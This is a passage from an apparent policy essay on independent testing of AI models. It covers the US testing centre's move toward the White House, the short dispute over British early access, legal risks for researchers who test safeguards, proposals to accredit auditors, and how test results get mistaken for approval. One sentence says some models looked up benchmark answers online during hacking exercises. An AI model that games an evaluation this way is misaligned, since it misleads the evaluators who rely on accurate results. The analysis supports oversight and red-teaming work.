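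The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, so the exact arrangement is uncertain.

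Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The more immediate problem is that the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, which led Congress to ask for an explanation in August. It still publishes guidance on methods, such as its November draft on measuring uplift, but buyers cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

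Cairncross also helps run the task force's working group on the accord. If the reported arrangement is correct, one official supervises both the government's testers and the companies' promise to police themselves. He could usefully have the centre check the companies' auditors, but a critical report from the centre could also reflect badly on the accord he is responsible for.

The National Security Agency faces a similar conflict in the classified test of hacking skill, because it both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it. If models could look up the benchmark's answers online, as some did in other hacking exercises, the agency might designate a model that was good at searching but only average at hacking. It would then have to notice its own mistake.

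The UK institute has more money and publishes more, but nearly all the leading developers whose models it wants to test are American. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute new models before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which recounts the Politico story, says officials argued that the US should be first to check American companies' systems. The companies reportedly did not object. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners.

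That concern has some merit, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software could expose American networks if it leaked from a foreign laboratory. A short head start would address it, but making the British testers wait until public release would keep them from finding flaws while the developer could still fix them easily.

The request may not explain everything Anthropic did. Kommersant links it to the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, so the first may have come before the request.

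On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately replied to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The short dispute showed that the institute's access depends on a foreign government's tolerance as well as the developers' consent, so the lack of a British report on a model is not evidence about the model itself.

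### When a test breaks the rules

Independent researchers also take legal risks that a developer's own staff do not. The terms of service for commercial models commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, which is what a safeguard test tries to do, so a developer can close a researcher's account mid-study. OpenAI switched off account bans for the UK institute's testers, but a doctoral student has no such arrangement. Researchers may also avoid the companies that enforce their terms most strictly, which would leave the public with the least evidence about those companies' products.

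American researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Because the policy concerns security flaws, it would probably protect someone who tests whether a chatbot reveals another claimant's address. It is less clear whether it would cover sending 10,000 prompts to find out if the chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names.

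In 2024 a group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Because criminals could also call themselves researchers, the promise would have to depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately first and leaving other users' data alone.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate over published findings if the evaluators follow rules on disclosure, user data and disruption. But each signatory sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so the promise does not protect researchers whom the signatory turns down.

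A developer's permission does not help if the test could produce illegal material. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, including one made with AI, so a tester who asks an image generator for one would commit an offence if the safeguard failed. Testers usually check instead whether the model can produce adult nudity and, separately, realistic pictures of children. If it can do both, they infer that it could combine them. This gives some evidence about the model's ability, but very little about whether its safeguards would stop a determined user.

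In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to allow direct tests. Ministers could authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child abuse. The power would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. No test would be lawful until ministers had decided whom to authorise and on what conditions, and anyone without authorisation would still risk prosecution.

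### Proposals for accreditation

The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal aims to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. A firm could then report a serious flaw without fearing that the developer would hire someone else next time.

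The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and an administration that wanted more lenient audits could pressure it instead of the auditors. Assigning audits at random among accredited firms would make that harder, though officials could still influence which firms were accredited.

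Opt-in fees create another weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. That would matter less if large buyers refused to buy models without an audit from the clearinghouse, or if states required one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the future role of AI auditors with that of accounting firms. A small team that specialises in Khmer or housing law may also be unable to afford accreditation.

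Delay is a harder problem. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so a three-month audit could describe a model the company had already replaced. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A clearinghouse that accredited firms for their skill with a particular test would soon have to redo the accreditation. It could begin with rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping, security and the right to publish, which would go out of date more slowly.

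Developers would also have to show confidential models and records to a firm they did not choose. That firm might work for a rival the following month. A thief who stole a model's weights from a poorly protected auditor could also remove every safeguard. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, but the developer would then control the equipment and could watch what the auditors tested.

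The Federation of American Scientists proposes that assessors for the classified benchmark come from federally funded centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the non-profit MITRE. These centres' agreements with the government restrict their outside work. Government agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The federation considers the extra cost manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department.

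The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department would designate them and the NSA is part of that department. The public would also have to trust two secret judgements instead of one. The government could publish how many times the assessors and the NSA disagreed without revealing anything about the benchmark, and that would at least show whether the second opinion ever made a difference.

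### When a test becomes a seal of approval

People can read more into a test than its designers intended. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicted in August that banks and other regulated companies might treat the voluntary federal assessment as something like a seal of inspection. Because the framework is secret, a bank could learn that a model had been assessed but not what the assessment found.

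A bank could also misread "covered frontier model" as "approved", when the label is a sign of danger. Even a model with a low score might invent interest rates or reveal a customer's balance, because the benchmark does not test for either.

Buyers like seals of approval because they save work. A small bank cannot repeat a government test, and its regulator may ask only whether it checked the supplier. If the test covered a different risk or an older version, the supplier's sales staff have no reason to say so. The tester is in the best position to prevent misunderstanding, by stating the test's limits next to the result on the first page, where a supplier can't easily quote the result without them.

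For the welfare agency's chatbot, such a statement might read:

> We tested version 4.2 of the benefits chatbot from 2 to 13 March, in English only. Four testers, including a former caseworker, spent 210 hours on it. They could read its hidden instructions and switch off its filter, but could not see its training data. They looked for disclosure of personal data and found none. They also looked for wrong advice on lodgers' income and found three kinds. The supplier has fixed two of these, and we have retested one. We did not test advice on disability payments, other languages or the submission of claims. The supplier paid us a fixed fee and buys nothing else from us. It could correct factual errors in this report but not remove findings. It told us it had commissioned one other test this year, which it has not published. These results do not certify that the chatbot is safe, and they no longer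 apply if its model, instructions or tools change.
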